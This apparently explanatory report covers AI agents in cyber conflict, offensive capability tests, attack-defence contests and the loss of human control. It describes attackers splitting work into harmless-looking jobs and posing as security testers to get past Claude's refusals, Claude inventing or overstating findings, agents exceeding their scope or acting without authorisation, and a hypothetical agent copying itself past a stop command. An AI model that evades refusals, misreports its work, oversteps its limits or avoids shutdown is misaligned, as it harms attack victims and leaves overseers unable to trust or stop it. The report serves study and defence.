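# AI arms races in cyber conflict and the loss of human control

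## What are automated cyber conflict and loss of human control?

Cyber conflict is the use of computer networks to spy on, steal from or sabotage an opponent, and the opponent's efforts to prevent this. States and criminals have fought this way for decades. Attackers and defenders have long used software to speed up parts of the work, but people chose the targets, wrote most of the code and decided what to do when a plan failed. In automated cyber conflict, AI agents do much of this instead. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without an instruction for each one. Many of these agents are coding systems, meaning AI models or agents that write, test and change software, including software for breaking into other people's computers.

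Loss of human control is the main worry about this development. A person who approves countermeasures one at a time cannot keep pace with a program that acts every second. An organisation that removes the person to gain speed gives up some control, and how much depends on what the agents do and on what "control" means.

### One intrusion, from both sides

Suppose a criminal group wants a hospital's patient records. It would usually start by looking for a vulnerability, a flaw in software that weakens its security, perhaps in the web server behind the hospital's appointments page. A person used to do this by reading code, or by running a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of malformed inputs, and then working out which crashes mattered. AI agents can now read the code themselves. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues,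 2026), a survey from the US Army Cyber Institute, describes one called Aardvark, which OpenAI built for defenders. It reads source code, checks each new change for flaws, tests suspected flaws in a sealed environment and drafts repairs. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, and no repair exists for it.

Next the group needs an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in. Writing one used to take a specialist, and this kind of preparation usually took up most of a campaign's time. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of publicly known flaws when given a description of each. The same agents did poorly on zero-days, but later systems that split the job among several specialised agents did better. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had discovered and exploited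 flaws on its own in controlled tests, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

The web server holds nothing worth stealing. To reach the records, the intruders have to map the network, steal passwords, gain an administrator's rights and move from machine to machine. A person did this by typing a command, reading the result and choosing the next one. In figures from 2025, the security company CrowdStrike put the average time from the first compromised machine to the second at about 48 minutes. Sophos, another security company, reported that about 11 hours passed before intruders first tried to take over the system that manages an organisation's accounts.

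AISI measures how well agents do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for it. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A much harder range called Zero Energy followed eight months later, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newest model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes, for about $50 of computing. It also lists large caveats: AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no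 security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is good evidence that an agent can find its way through a reasonably secure network, but weak evidence that it can do so while somebody tries to stop it.

Last, the group copies the records to a machine it controls, preferably disguised as ordinary traffic. A person used to sort through the files and choose what to take, and Sophos found that theft came about three days after entry on average. In experiments, agents have reproduced whole breaches, from the first exploit to the removal of data. But Dotterrer and colleagues report that the agents often stopped after one objective, or worked on a minor misconfiguration instead of a serious flaw nearby. The Zero Energy runs suggest that this weakness is shrinking.

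Meanwhile the hospital must detect the intruder, contain the damage and patch the flaw. To detect intruders, analysts used to sort through alerts from monitoring software and judge which were real. An agent can go through these alerts continuously.

Containment means cutting off the web server, locking the stolen accounts or changing the firewall's rules. A mistake can do harm, since the disconnected server may be one the wards rely on. Engineers used to weigh that risk case by case. Agents trained by trial and error on simulated networks can now choose such actions very quickly. But Dotterrer and colleagues write that these agents do not transfer readily to networks of another size or layout, and that the simulations tend to assume complete knowledge of the network, which no real defender has.

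A patch is the change that removes the flaw. Traditionally, a programmer wrote and tested the patch, and administrators then installed it on every affected machine. Coding systems have made the writing much faster. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) previewed a speech in which Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), pointed out that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Installation still depends on each organisation. *Artificial Intelligence Is Empowering Cyberdefense* (IEEE Computer Society, 2026) reports that leading security teams use groups of agents to finish all three defensive steps in hours instead of days, but it is a promotional summary and probably describes the best case. Even hours may be too long if an intruder needs 48 minutes to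 reach a second machine.

### In, on and out of the loop

How much of this a person still decides varies from one deployment to the next. The NCSC sorts deployments into three kinds in its advice on AI agents, which Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, summarises:

- In the loop, a person must approve each action. The hospital's agent drafts an order to disconnect the web server, and nothing happens until the engineer on duty clicks "approve".
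- On the loop, a person watches and can stop the system. The agent disconnects machines by itself while the engineer follows along on a screen, with a button that halts it.
- Out of the loop, no person can step in before the action takes effect. An attacking agent sits inside a network with no link back to its operators, because the link might give it away. It picks the next machine and breaks in, and the operators find out later.

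These are less distinct in practice. If the hospital's agent can lock a thousand accounts in two seconds, the engineer with the button is officially on the loop but effectively out of it. The NCSC also wants operators to be able to "pull the plug" at any moment. Turner notes that this may require cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the underlying model, as well as stopping its own process. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

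### Three ways to lose control

Most writing on AI and loss of control doesn't define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving them requires a working cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. In cyber conflict this can happen in three ways, each of which can occur without the others.

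People may be too slow to decide. The hospital's agent notices the intruder, drafts an order to disconnect the records server and waits. The engineer approves it forty minutes later, and by then the records are gone. The agent has done exactly what its owners wanted, and the outcome is one the criminals chose.

An operator may be unable to direct or stop its own agent. Suppose the hospital hires a security firm to test its defences, and the firm's agent copies itself to a machine that the stop command does not reach. The agent keeps breaking into systems all weekend, even though the staff decided promptly and no other automated system was involved. In a milder, real case, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine evaluation on 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents under test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without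 authorisation.

Interacting systems may also produce an outcome nobody chose. The hospital and its drug supplier each run a defensive agent. The hospital's agent proposes blocking some odd traffic from the supplier. The supplier's agent flags the sudden loss of traffic as a sign of intrusion and proposes a block in return. After three days of this, the hospital cannot order medicines. Both agents followed their instructions, and engineers on both sides had plenty of time to consider each block and approved every one. Human approval does not prevent this kind of failure, because each block is sensible on its own.

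Dotterrer and colleagues use the related term "control deficit" for the widening gap between what agents can do and the means people have to secure, understand and govern them. This gap makes all three failures more likely, but it is not itself one of them.

Control is also relative, and Chin and colleagues insist on specifying who has it and at what level. The hospital can lose control of its records while its surgeons keep working, and the criminals who took the records may have been in control throughout.

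### The threshold for a highly autonomous system

Researchers use the term highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA, for a system that could run an entire cyber campaign without supervision, at the level of about ten experienced people who work for several months and spend up to a million dollars. That level comes from a scale of "operational capacity" (OC) by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation:

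| Level | Typical operation | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur's attempt over several days | 1 | up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | A professional opportunist's effort over several weeks | 1 | up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | A criminal syndicate's campaign | up to 10 | up to $1 million |
| OC4 | A standard operation by a state such as Iran or North Korea | up to 100 | up to $10 million |
| OC5 | A top-priority operation by the United States, China or Russia | up to 1,000 | up to $1 billion |

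The definition sets the threshold at OC3 for two reasons. Attackers below that level are mostly opportunistic, while those at OC3 can sustain a campaign for months and seriously harm well-defended targets, as criminals did in 2021 to Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier. OC3 is also the level at which operations become useful to states for high-priority espionage, attacks on infrastructure or planting access ahead of a war. The definition requires full autonomy because a system that needs no people could keep attacking on its own if its operators lost control of it, which ordinary malicious software can do only crudely. The system must therefore be able to obtain computing power and money, coordinate its own copies and avoid shutdown, in addition to hacking.

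Nobody has shown that such a system exists. A five-hour run through an unmonitored network does not test whether an agent can stay hidden for months or cover its own costs. The same researchers guessed that one would appear between 2028 and 2030, assuming that the length of tasks agents can complete would keep doubling every seven or eight months. That guess now looks too late. In February 2026 AISI put the doubling time for cyber tasks at 4.7 months, and two models have since beaten that trend by a wide margin, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or a new, faster trend.

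### Who competes, and with what

States want secrets and the means of sabotage, and some want money. The tracing firm Elliptic attributes more than $2 billion of cryptocurrency theft in 2025 to North Korea. States also defend against attacks. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the UK is planning a national "Cyber Shield" in which "red" agents look for weaknesses and "blue" agents guard against them, possibly without human intervention. Criminal groups live off extortion and theft. Security firms sell protection, and clients also hire them to break into their systems and find flaws before criminals do. AI developers compete to build the best coding models, which all the other groups use. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors' operations but leave their goals largely unchanged.

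All of them draw on the same skill. Someone who wants to repair a flaw must first find it, and the surest proof that a flaw is real is an exploit that works, so defenders write exploits too. The two jobs part ways only at the end, when one person writes a patch and the other breaks in. Even the patch can help an attacker, because the public notice that goes with it describes the flaw to anyone who wants to strike the machines that have not yet installed it. (The GPT-4 agents that managed 87% were working from just such descriptions.)

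The same AI capabilities are used for both defence and attack. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models, of the kind it otherwise tests as attackers, to search a test copy of its own research platform for configuration mistakes, and it found and fixed several real ones. It is more common for attackers to use tools built for defence. In November, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported an NCSC warning that organisations in several sectors are reporting attacks with agent software designed for "red teaming", which means attacking a system with its owner's permission in order to improve it. Developers can train models to refuse requests that look malicious, and the leading developers do. But a request to find a security flaw in a server reads much the same whoever sends it, and it is hard to see how a model could become excellent at repairs while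 staying poor at attacks.

Improvements therefore reach everyone at roughly the same time, and no party can count on staying ahead for long. Each has a reason to let its agents act sooner and with fewer approvals, since a rival's agents may already be doing so. The claim to be tested is that this competition could leave people watching a conflict that they started and still fund but no longer direct. People could lose control at one level and keep it at another. For example, an engineer who stops approving each server disconnection has lost little control as long as somebody can still stop the whole operation.

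## What happens when coding systems are set against each other in tests?

Researchers staged small versions of this competition long before AI agents existed. In these contests, they give rival programs opposing goals on a closed computer or network and do not intervene until the contest ends. The results are a poor guide to how a conflict between states would go, but the organisers can log and replay every move, which nobody can do with a real intrusion. They can also include an opponent, which AISI's Zero Energy runs lacked.

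### Core War and the Digital Red Queen

Core War is a programming game from 1984, when A. K. Dewdney described it in *Scientific American*. Players write small programs, called warriors, in a simple language called Redcode. A simulator loads the warriors at random places in one circular memory, typically 8,000 cells with one instruction in each, and executes one instruction from each warrior in turn. Nothing separates code from data, so a warrior can overwrite any cell, including the one its opponent is about to execute. A process ends when it executes a DAT instruction, and the last warrior still running wins. Some warriors scatter DATs throughout the memory. Others copy themselves into many places, or scan for their opponent before attacking.

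For most of the game's history, people wrote the warriors by hand or bred them through random mutation. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a large language model, the kind of AI that chatbots run on, to produce them. The title comes from *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. Biologists borrowed the name for the hypothesis that a species has to keep adapting just to hold its position, because its rivals and parasites adapt too. Rivals that keep adapting to each other in this way show Red Queen dynamics.

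The experiment starts from a single warrior, w₀. In round t, the system searches for the warrior

w_t = arg max_w E[Fitness(w; w₀, …, w_{t−1})]

Each new champion is the program that does best on average when it shares the memory with every earlier champion, all of which stay unchanged. Fitness rewards both surviving and killing. A battle among N programs has N points, divided equally among its time steps, and the programs still alive at each step split that step's points. If one of two programs kills the other halfway through, it finishes with 1.5 points and the loser with 0.5.

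A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, modifies the warriors. It receives a short Redcode manual and an existing warrior, and is asked to change the warrior in ways that might improve it. It isn't told how earlier battles went. The simulator then runs the modified warrior's battles. The system groups warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they touch, and keeps a new warrior if it does better than the best so far in its group. This grouping preserves unusual designs that are weak now but may lead to strong ones later. When the researchers removed it, the search got significantly worse.

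The first experiment ran a single round against each of 294 human-designed warriors. A warrior that the model wrote in one go beat only 1.7% of the human designs on average. After 1,000 steps of evolution against each opponent, the resulting warriors together beat or matched 283 of the 294. Each one alone beat or matched only 27.9% on average, because it was specialised for the opponent it had evolved against.

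Over many rounds, however, champions could beat or match a growing share of human designs that they had not met before. The researchers ran the full process 96 times from different starting warriors, and one champion they picked out as an example beat 80% of those designs outright. Champions from separate runs also increasingly did well and badly against the same opponents, although their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to mammals and insects evolving eyes independently. The convergence is weak and shows up only in statistics over many runs. On the fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

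Training each new warrior against all past opponents, rather than only the latest, makes the search less likely to go in circles. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. If each new warrior only has to beat the one before it, the search can go from A to C to B and back to A forever without making progress. If the old champions remain as opponents, A cannot return as easily, because it also has to face C, which beats it. The search then has to find a warrior that copes with all three. Cycles can still occur, because a warrior can do well on average and still lose to one particular predecessor. Training against the full history produced 77% fewer of these three-way cycles than training against the latest champion alone.

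In one respect this is only half a Red Queen race, because the old champions never answer back. The newcomer adapts to a fixed crowd, and the crowd changes less and less as it grows, which by itself explains some of the settling down within each run. Real attackers and defenders all adapt at once. (The mathematical models of arms races, which come later, deal with that case.)

Core War also leaves out most of what makes a real network hard to defend. Both warriors start on equal terms with the same goal, whereas an intruder and a defender have different jobs and know different things. The system can try thousands of warriors because failures do no harm, but a failed break-in may alert the victim. Most importantly, a warrior has only itself to protect, and no users depend on the memory it bombs.

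### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven machines competed, with no human help allowed. The archive on Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page lists 96 rounds in a little over nine hours. Each machine ran its own copies of the same network services, which were small programs written for the contest with flaws hidden in them. It had to find the flaws, patch its own copies, keep them working and write exploits against its six rivals' copies. The machines used no language models and relied instead on fuzzing and on mathematical methods for working out which inputs would reach a given piece of code.

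Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they designed. For each service in each round, a machine earned

100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 for a dead service to 1 for one that worked as well and nearly as fast as the original. Security was 2 if no rival broke in and 1 if any did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the number of rivals the machine broke into. Installing a patch took the service down for one round, reducing availability to 0, because the designers wanted to imitate the real effects of downtime. Rivals could also download the patched program and study it. A machine that was landing no attacks lost 100 points for each round in which a rival broke in and 200 points once for installing a patch, so a patch raised its total score only if it prevented more than two rounds of intrusion.

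Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million prize with 270,042 points. Team Shellphish (2017), which placed third, reports in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that Mayhem landed its last exploit in round 49 and was offline for most of the second half. Its services kept running, though, and a service that nobody breaks into earns 200 points a round without any further action.

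How well would a machine have done by sitting still from the start? A security analyst worked this out from the raw data: fuzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, put the total at 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000. Team Shellphish made the same calculation separately and got a slightly lower total, but also third place. They then recalculated their own machine's score under other strategies:

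| What Mechanical Phish might have done | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch every service once (its actual strategy) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch only after launching its own exploit | 271,506 | 1st |
| Nothing at all | 255,678 | 3rd |

These estimates assume that an exploit that worked on any rival would also have worked on the idle machine, and they miss any exploit that failed only because every rival had already patched. Still, two people or teams working separately gave the idle machine the same rank. The result makes sense because the machines successfully attacked only 20 of the 82 services, so most patches guarded against attacks that never came.

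Some patches did more damage than the attacks. Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 services and had to withdraw 17 of them, 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they slowed it too much. Fewer than 2% had gone wrong on earlier practice programs, so the team had dropped its final checks. It lost about 17,000 points from the downtime alone, roughly twice the gap between second and third place. Price and colleagues report that at least two teams seriously slowed their own services with flawed patches. One machine left dead services in place because its builders had, at the last minute, removed the code that reacted to poor availability. Another withdrew patches that were working perfectly, when the problem was an unrelated service using too much of the processor they shared.

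Some systems also used deception and other tricks, all of which people had devised beforehand. One team's patches contained a decoy, an easy-looking flaw that no attack could reach on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted exploits on it. Several teams hid back doors in their patches in case a rival copied them, though no rival did. Another trick was an exploit that, after scoring, went into an endless loop to tie up the victim's processor. The builders could not intervene during play, even to restart a stalled machine, but the organisers kept control of the contest throughout, launching every attack themselves and capping the number.

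DEF CON, the hacking conference held alongside the final, invited the winner, Mayhem, to go straight on to its own tournament against 14 of the world's best human teams. According to DARPA (2016), programme manager Mike Walker said beforehand that any finish except last place "would be shocking". Mayhem finished last with 72,047 points, against 73,368 for the human team just above it and 113,555 for the winners (LegitBS, 2016). It had been ahead of some of the human teams many times during the game.

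### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, used language models and real software, but the teams no longer attacked each other. The seven finalists searched the same code for flaws and patched what they found. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of the contest, describes a final that ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted most of the flaws by hand in widely used open-source programs such as curl, which transfers data between computers, and Wireshark, which inspects network traffic. The largest program had 4.9 million lines of code, far more than the miniature services used in 2016.

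Together, the finalists found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number, so lower percentages are still in circulation. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11.

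DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts each success as a task, whether it is a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report, or a bundle that links these together. The $152 is therefore not the cost of making a program secure. Still, the seven teams spent only $359,000 in all, and patches took 45 minutes on average.

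Over nine years, the systems had become much better at finding and repairing flaws, but they still broke down when left unattended. The ranking depended mostly on which ones kept running. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, and built most of that lead after the second- and third-placed systems had stopped working. Another finalist generated more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. Zhang and colleagues, many of whom work at Georgia Tech, which supplied part of the winning team, tested ordinary tools on the same flaws. Plain fuzzing could find 34 of the 63, and an off-the-shelf coding agent could patch 33 when given proof of each flaw. A system that did only these basic things reliably would have finished in the top three.

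In the same tests, some patches built without errors, stopped the known attack and passed the program's own tests, but were still wrong. Two reviewers had to read the patches to discover this, which took two person-weeks, while producing the patches cost about $340 in model fees. A defender that installs its patches without human review would have installed the faulty ones too.

The contest led to real repairs. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists found 83 flaws in more than 30 commercial and open-source projects, including Android and Linux, during a follow-up programme that ended the next March. China holds its own yearly contest, the Robot Hacking Games, but Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* notes that little is known about it abroad.

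### Agents that attack and defend at once

Recent experiments again include an opponent, this time with AI agents on both sides. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform where people practise hacking. The two sides had 15 minutes and identical computers with security flaws. On each side, one agent defended its own computer with full administrator's rights, while another attacked the opponent's computer knowing only its network address. All the agents ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.

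Whether attack or defence came out ahead depends on what counts as a successful defence. Of the 46 teams, 28.3% broke into the opponent's computer. Defence was comfortably ahead if patching at least one flaw is enough, since 54.3% of teams did that. But only 23.9% patched a flaw and kept their service fully available, and only 15.2% did both and also kept the intruder out. Neither of these last two figures differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

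Balassone and colleagues take this as evidence against the common claim that AI favours attackers, but the evidence is fairly weak. With 46 teams, 15.2% is seven complete defences and 28.3% is thirteen break-ins, and a statistical test could easily miss a real difference of that size. Most of the agents were poor at both attack and defence, and 12 of the 23 matches ended in draws, usually with neither side capturing anything. Two of the seven researchers, including the lead author, work at Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested, and the researchers urge defenders to adopt tools like it.

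A captured file decided only 3 of the 11 matches that had a winner. In the other 8, the side whose service had more downtime lost. In one of the draws, a team broke in and stole a file worth 100 points but lost 100 points because its own service had been down. Nine years after the Cyber Grand Challenge, with completely different technology, defenders still struggled to secure a service without disrupting it.

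An attacking agent can also work for the defender. *RvB* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent breaks into a system and writes a report with the steps needed to repeat the attack. A second agent uses the report and the source code to locate the flaw, patch it and check that everything still works. If the first repair fails, it gets up to three more attempts. This is a sensible way to harden a system before a real attack, but real intruders don't give defenders such a report.

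*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the most ambitious of these experiments, uses whole networks rather than single computers. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), another group with members at Alias Robotics, first ran an attacking agent against undefended simulated networks. It achieved between 41% and 100% of its goals, depending on the network. When they added a defending agent that could harden machines, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack, the attacker's success fell to between 0% and 55%.

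Researchers compared three ways of placing the defence: one agent at a bottleneck in the network, a separate agent on every machine, or one central agent with full rights over all the machines. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the best arrangement reduced the attacker's success from complete to zero. In a military intelligence scenario, the attacker took all 16 machines when alone and none against a defender. A simulated company network was harder to defend. The defender slowed the attacker to a third of its former speed and reduced the number of captured machines by 45%, but the attacker still took a good part of the network.

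The outcome depended heavily on which model was defending. The researchers repeated the company scenario with a smaller model of their own, meant for organisations that cannot send their data to an outside provider. It detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model had, and removed malicious software the larger model had left alone. But it never changed the passwords, and it locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. Faster detection did not help because the model responded badly, though a person watching only its alerts might well have thought it was winning.

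These results are better evidence of a defender's value in a test than of whether defence wins on real networks. The defender in these simulations may have full control of every machine from the first minute, and no staff are trying to work while it changes the settings. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also observed some agents going beyond their assigned scope and some retrieving published solutions to the exercise they were supposed to solve.

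They also make a Red Queen argument. Attackers and defenders draw on the same models, so a better model should help both, and the contest should stay roughly level as the technology improves. This may be true, but the experiment doesn't show it, because it compares networks with and without a defender at only one moment in AI development. The smaller model's collapse on the company network also suggests that better models may help the two sides unequally. To test the argument, someone would have to repeat the contest with each new generation of models on both sides, as Kumar and colleagues did with their warriors, and see whether the score changes.

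## How much of a real cyber operation does AI now run?

In these contests and simulations, every computer under attack belonged to the organisers. Real operations are harder to study because attackers don't publish their logs. But in mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed somebody using its Claude models to break into other people's networks. Because the models ran on Anthropic's own service, the company could see much of what the attackers asked for and what they got.

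### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

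The group had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The system used Claude to split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic trains its models to refuse to take part in attacks, but each job looked harmless by itself, and the operators pretended to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Nearly all the hacking tools were freely available, and the group's own engineers mostly worked on connecting them to the model.

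People and AI divided the work as follows:

| Stage | What Claude did | What a person decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing victims | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once | Almost nothing |
| Breaking in | Found a flaw, wrote and tested an exploit, then used it (1–4 hours) | Whether to go ahead with the exploit (2–10 minutes) |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and tested where they worked | Whether to use them, and whether to enter especially sensitive systems |
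| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value (2–6 hours) | What to take and keep (5–20 minutes) |
| Keeping records | Wrote up every stage, so that another operator could take over | Nothing |

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. It infers this mainly from the pace, since at its peak the system made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than anyone can type. People were involved at only a few points, but their 10–20% of the work included the decisions that most affected who would be harmed and how badly.

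An operator spent a few minutes approving several hours of work, based on a report that the model had written. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude created a back-door account and downloaded the results before the operator reviewed anything. The reports were also unreliable, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it listed passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic writes that the operators had to validate every result carefully, which it regards as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Careful validation is hard to reconcile with a two-minute approval, so either the timings leave out some of the checking or the operators let some mistakes through.

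Outside critics doubted the account mainly because they could not check it. When a security company exposes a campaign, it usually publishes technical traces, such as the addresses of the attacking machines and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, so that other organisations can search their own logs for them. Anthropic published no such traces, named no victims, and gave no public evidence for the link to the Chinese state.

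Anthropic never defines the unit behind its 80–90% figure. The AI's share would be very large if the unit were commands, because a program issues thousands of them while a person types one instruction, but small if it were decisions to escalate.

Anthropic had the records of what Claude did, so its account of how the work was divided between Claude and the human operators is fairly good evidence, even if the percentage is rough. It could not see what the operators did with other tools, and its own statement is the only support for the attribution to a state.

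### Attacks since then

Attackers no longer have to build such a system themselves, because ready-made software frameworks for running attacking agents are widely available. The NCSC said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin, the NCSC named six of these frameworks and called Artex the most prominent. Artex was reportedly used in an October incident that compromised the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

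Less is known about these attacks than about the 2025 campaign. The NCSC has established that they are happening, but the evidence for Artex's role in the Commission incident comes from press reports. We also can't tell how many decisions attackers left to a tool just from knowing which one they used. The evidence may get worse. The NCSC noted that attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. If a group runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines, no company can notice the misuse as Anthropic did.

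According to the NCSC, the attacks exploit familiar weaknesses, and the tools don't give a typical attacker any ability that was previously out of reach. The agents are faster and cheaper than people, search more exhaustively and learn immediately from failed attempts. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now, though future frameworks could be stealthier.

Three weeks earlier, Martin had reported that experts saw no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. These observations can both be true if attackers are using AI for some attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand, because AI-assisted attacks would then increase faster than attacks as a whole.

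### What the newest models can do in tests

Because so little becomes public about real attacks, tests are still the better guide to what an agent could do if its operators let it. The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

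Each of these puzzles tests one skill, so AISI also uses ranges such as The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the original. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The original never got past that range's office network to the industrial part.

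Neither range had active defenders or much of the defensive software a company would normally run, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

The Zero Energy range partly answered this. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has automated security controls but still no security team. The most often quoted result, about five hours and $50, was GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. The medians were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

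The way the models got in may matter more than how long they took. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. This makes it less likely that they simply recognised a known exercise.

The setup error that gave the models a head start limits what the result shows about breaking in from outside. As Thesis9 explains, the models had no login details but could reach more internal systems than AISI had intended, much like an attacker who already has a foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI plans to run separate tests starting from outside the network and from a foothold inside it. It regards the present result as a minimum, because a model that passes a test might also have passed a harder one.

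The security company Irregular tried a different design, in which models attack real software and hardware without planted flaws. Depending on the challenge, a model may have to discover a zero-day or exploit a flaw that is already known. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
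| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but the labels are a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Neither model solved the elite challenges.

OpenAI gives its highest cyber rating, "Critical", to a model that meets either of two conditions without human help. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI considers the Zero Energy runs good support for it under the second condition. Irregular's results for the earlier Astra model offer less support under the first.

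AISI switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards for its test, but OpenAI released the model with them in place and vets users who want fewer restrictions. Such controls delay access to these capabilities, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tried to measure for how long. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Open models are also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at one of AISI's cyber ranges cost about $85 with the comparable Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far.

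If the gap between open and closed models stayed the same, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027. AISI warns against assuming it will, because it has not yet seen an open model match the unusually large jump closed models made in April 2026.

### When could one system run a whole campaign?

None of these systems can run a whole campaign unsupervised, as a HACCA could. The researchers who introduced that term estimate that HACCAs will arrive between 2028 and 2030. They based this on the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. A one-hour horizon at 50% means that the model succeeds at half of the tasks that take an expert an hour, however quickly the model works.

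Suppose the horizon is now h hours, the target is H hours, and the horizon doubles every d months. The wait is then

months = d × log₂(H / h)

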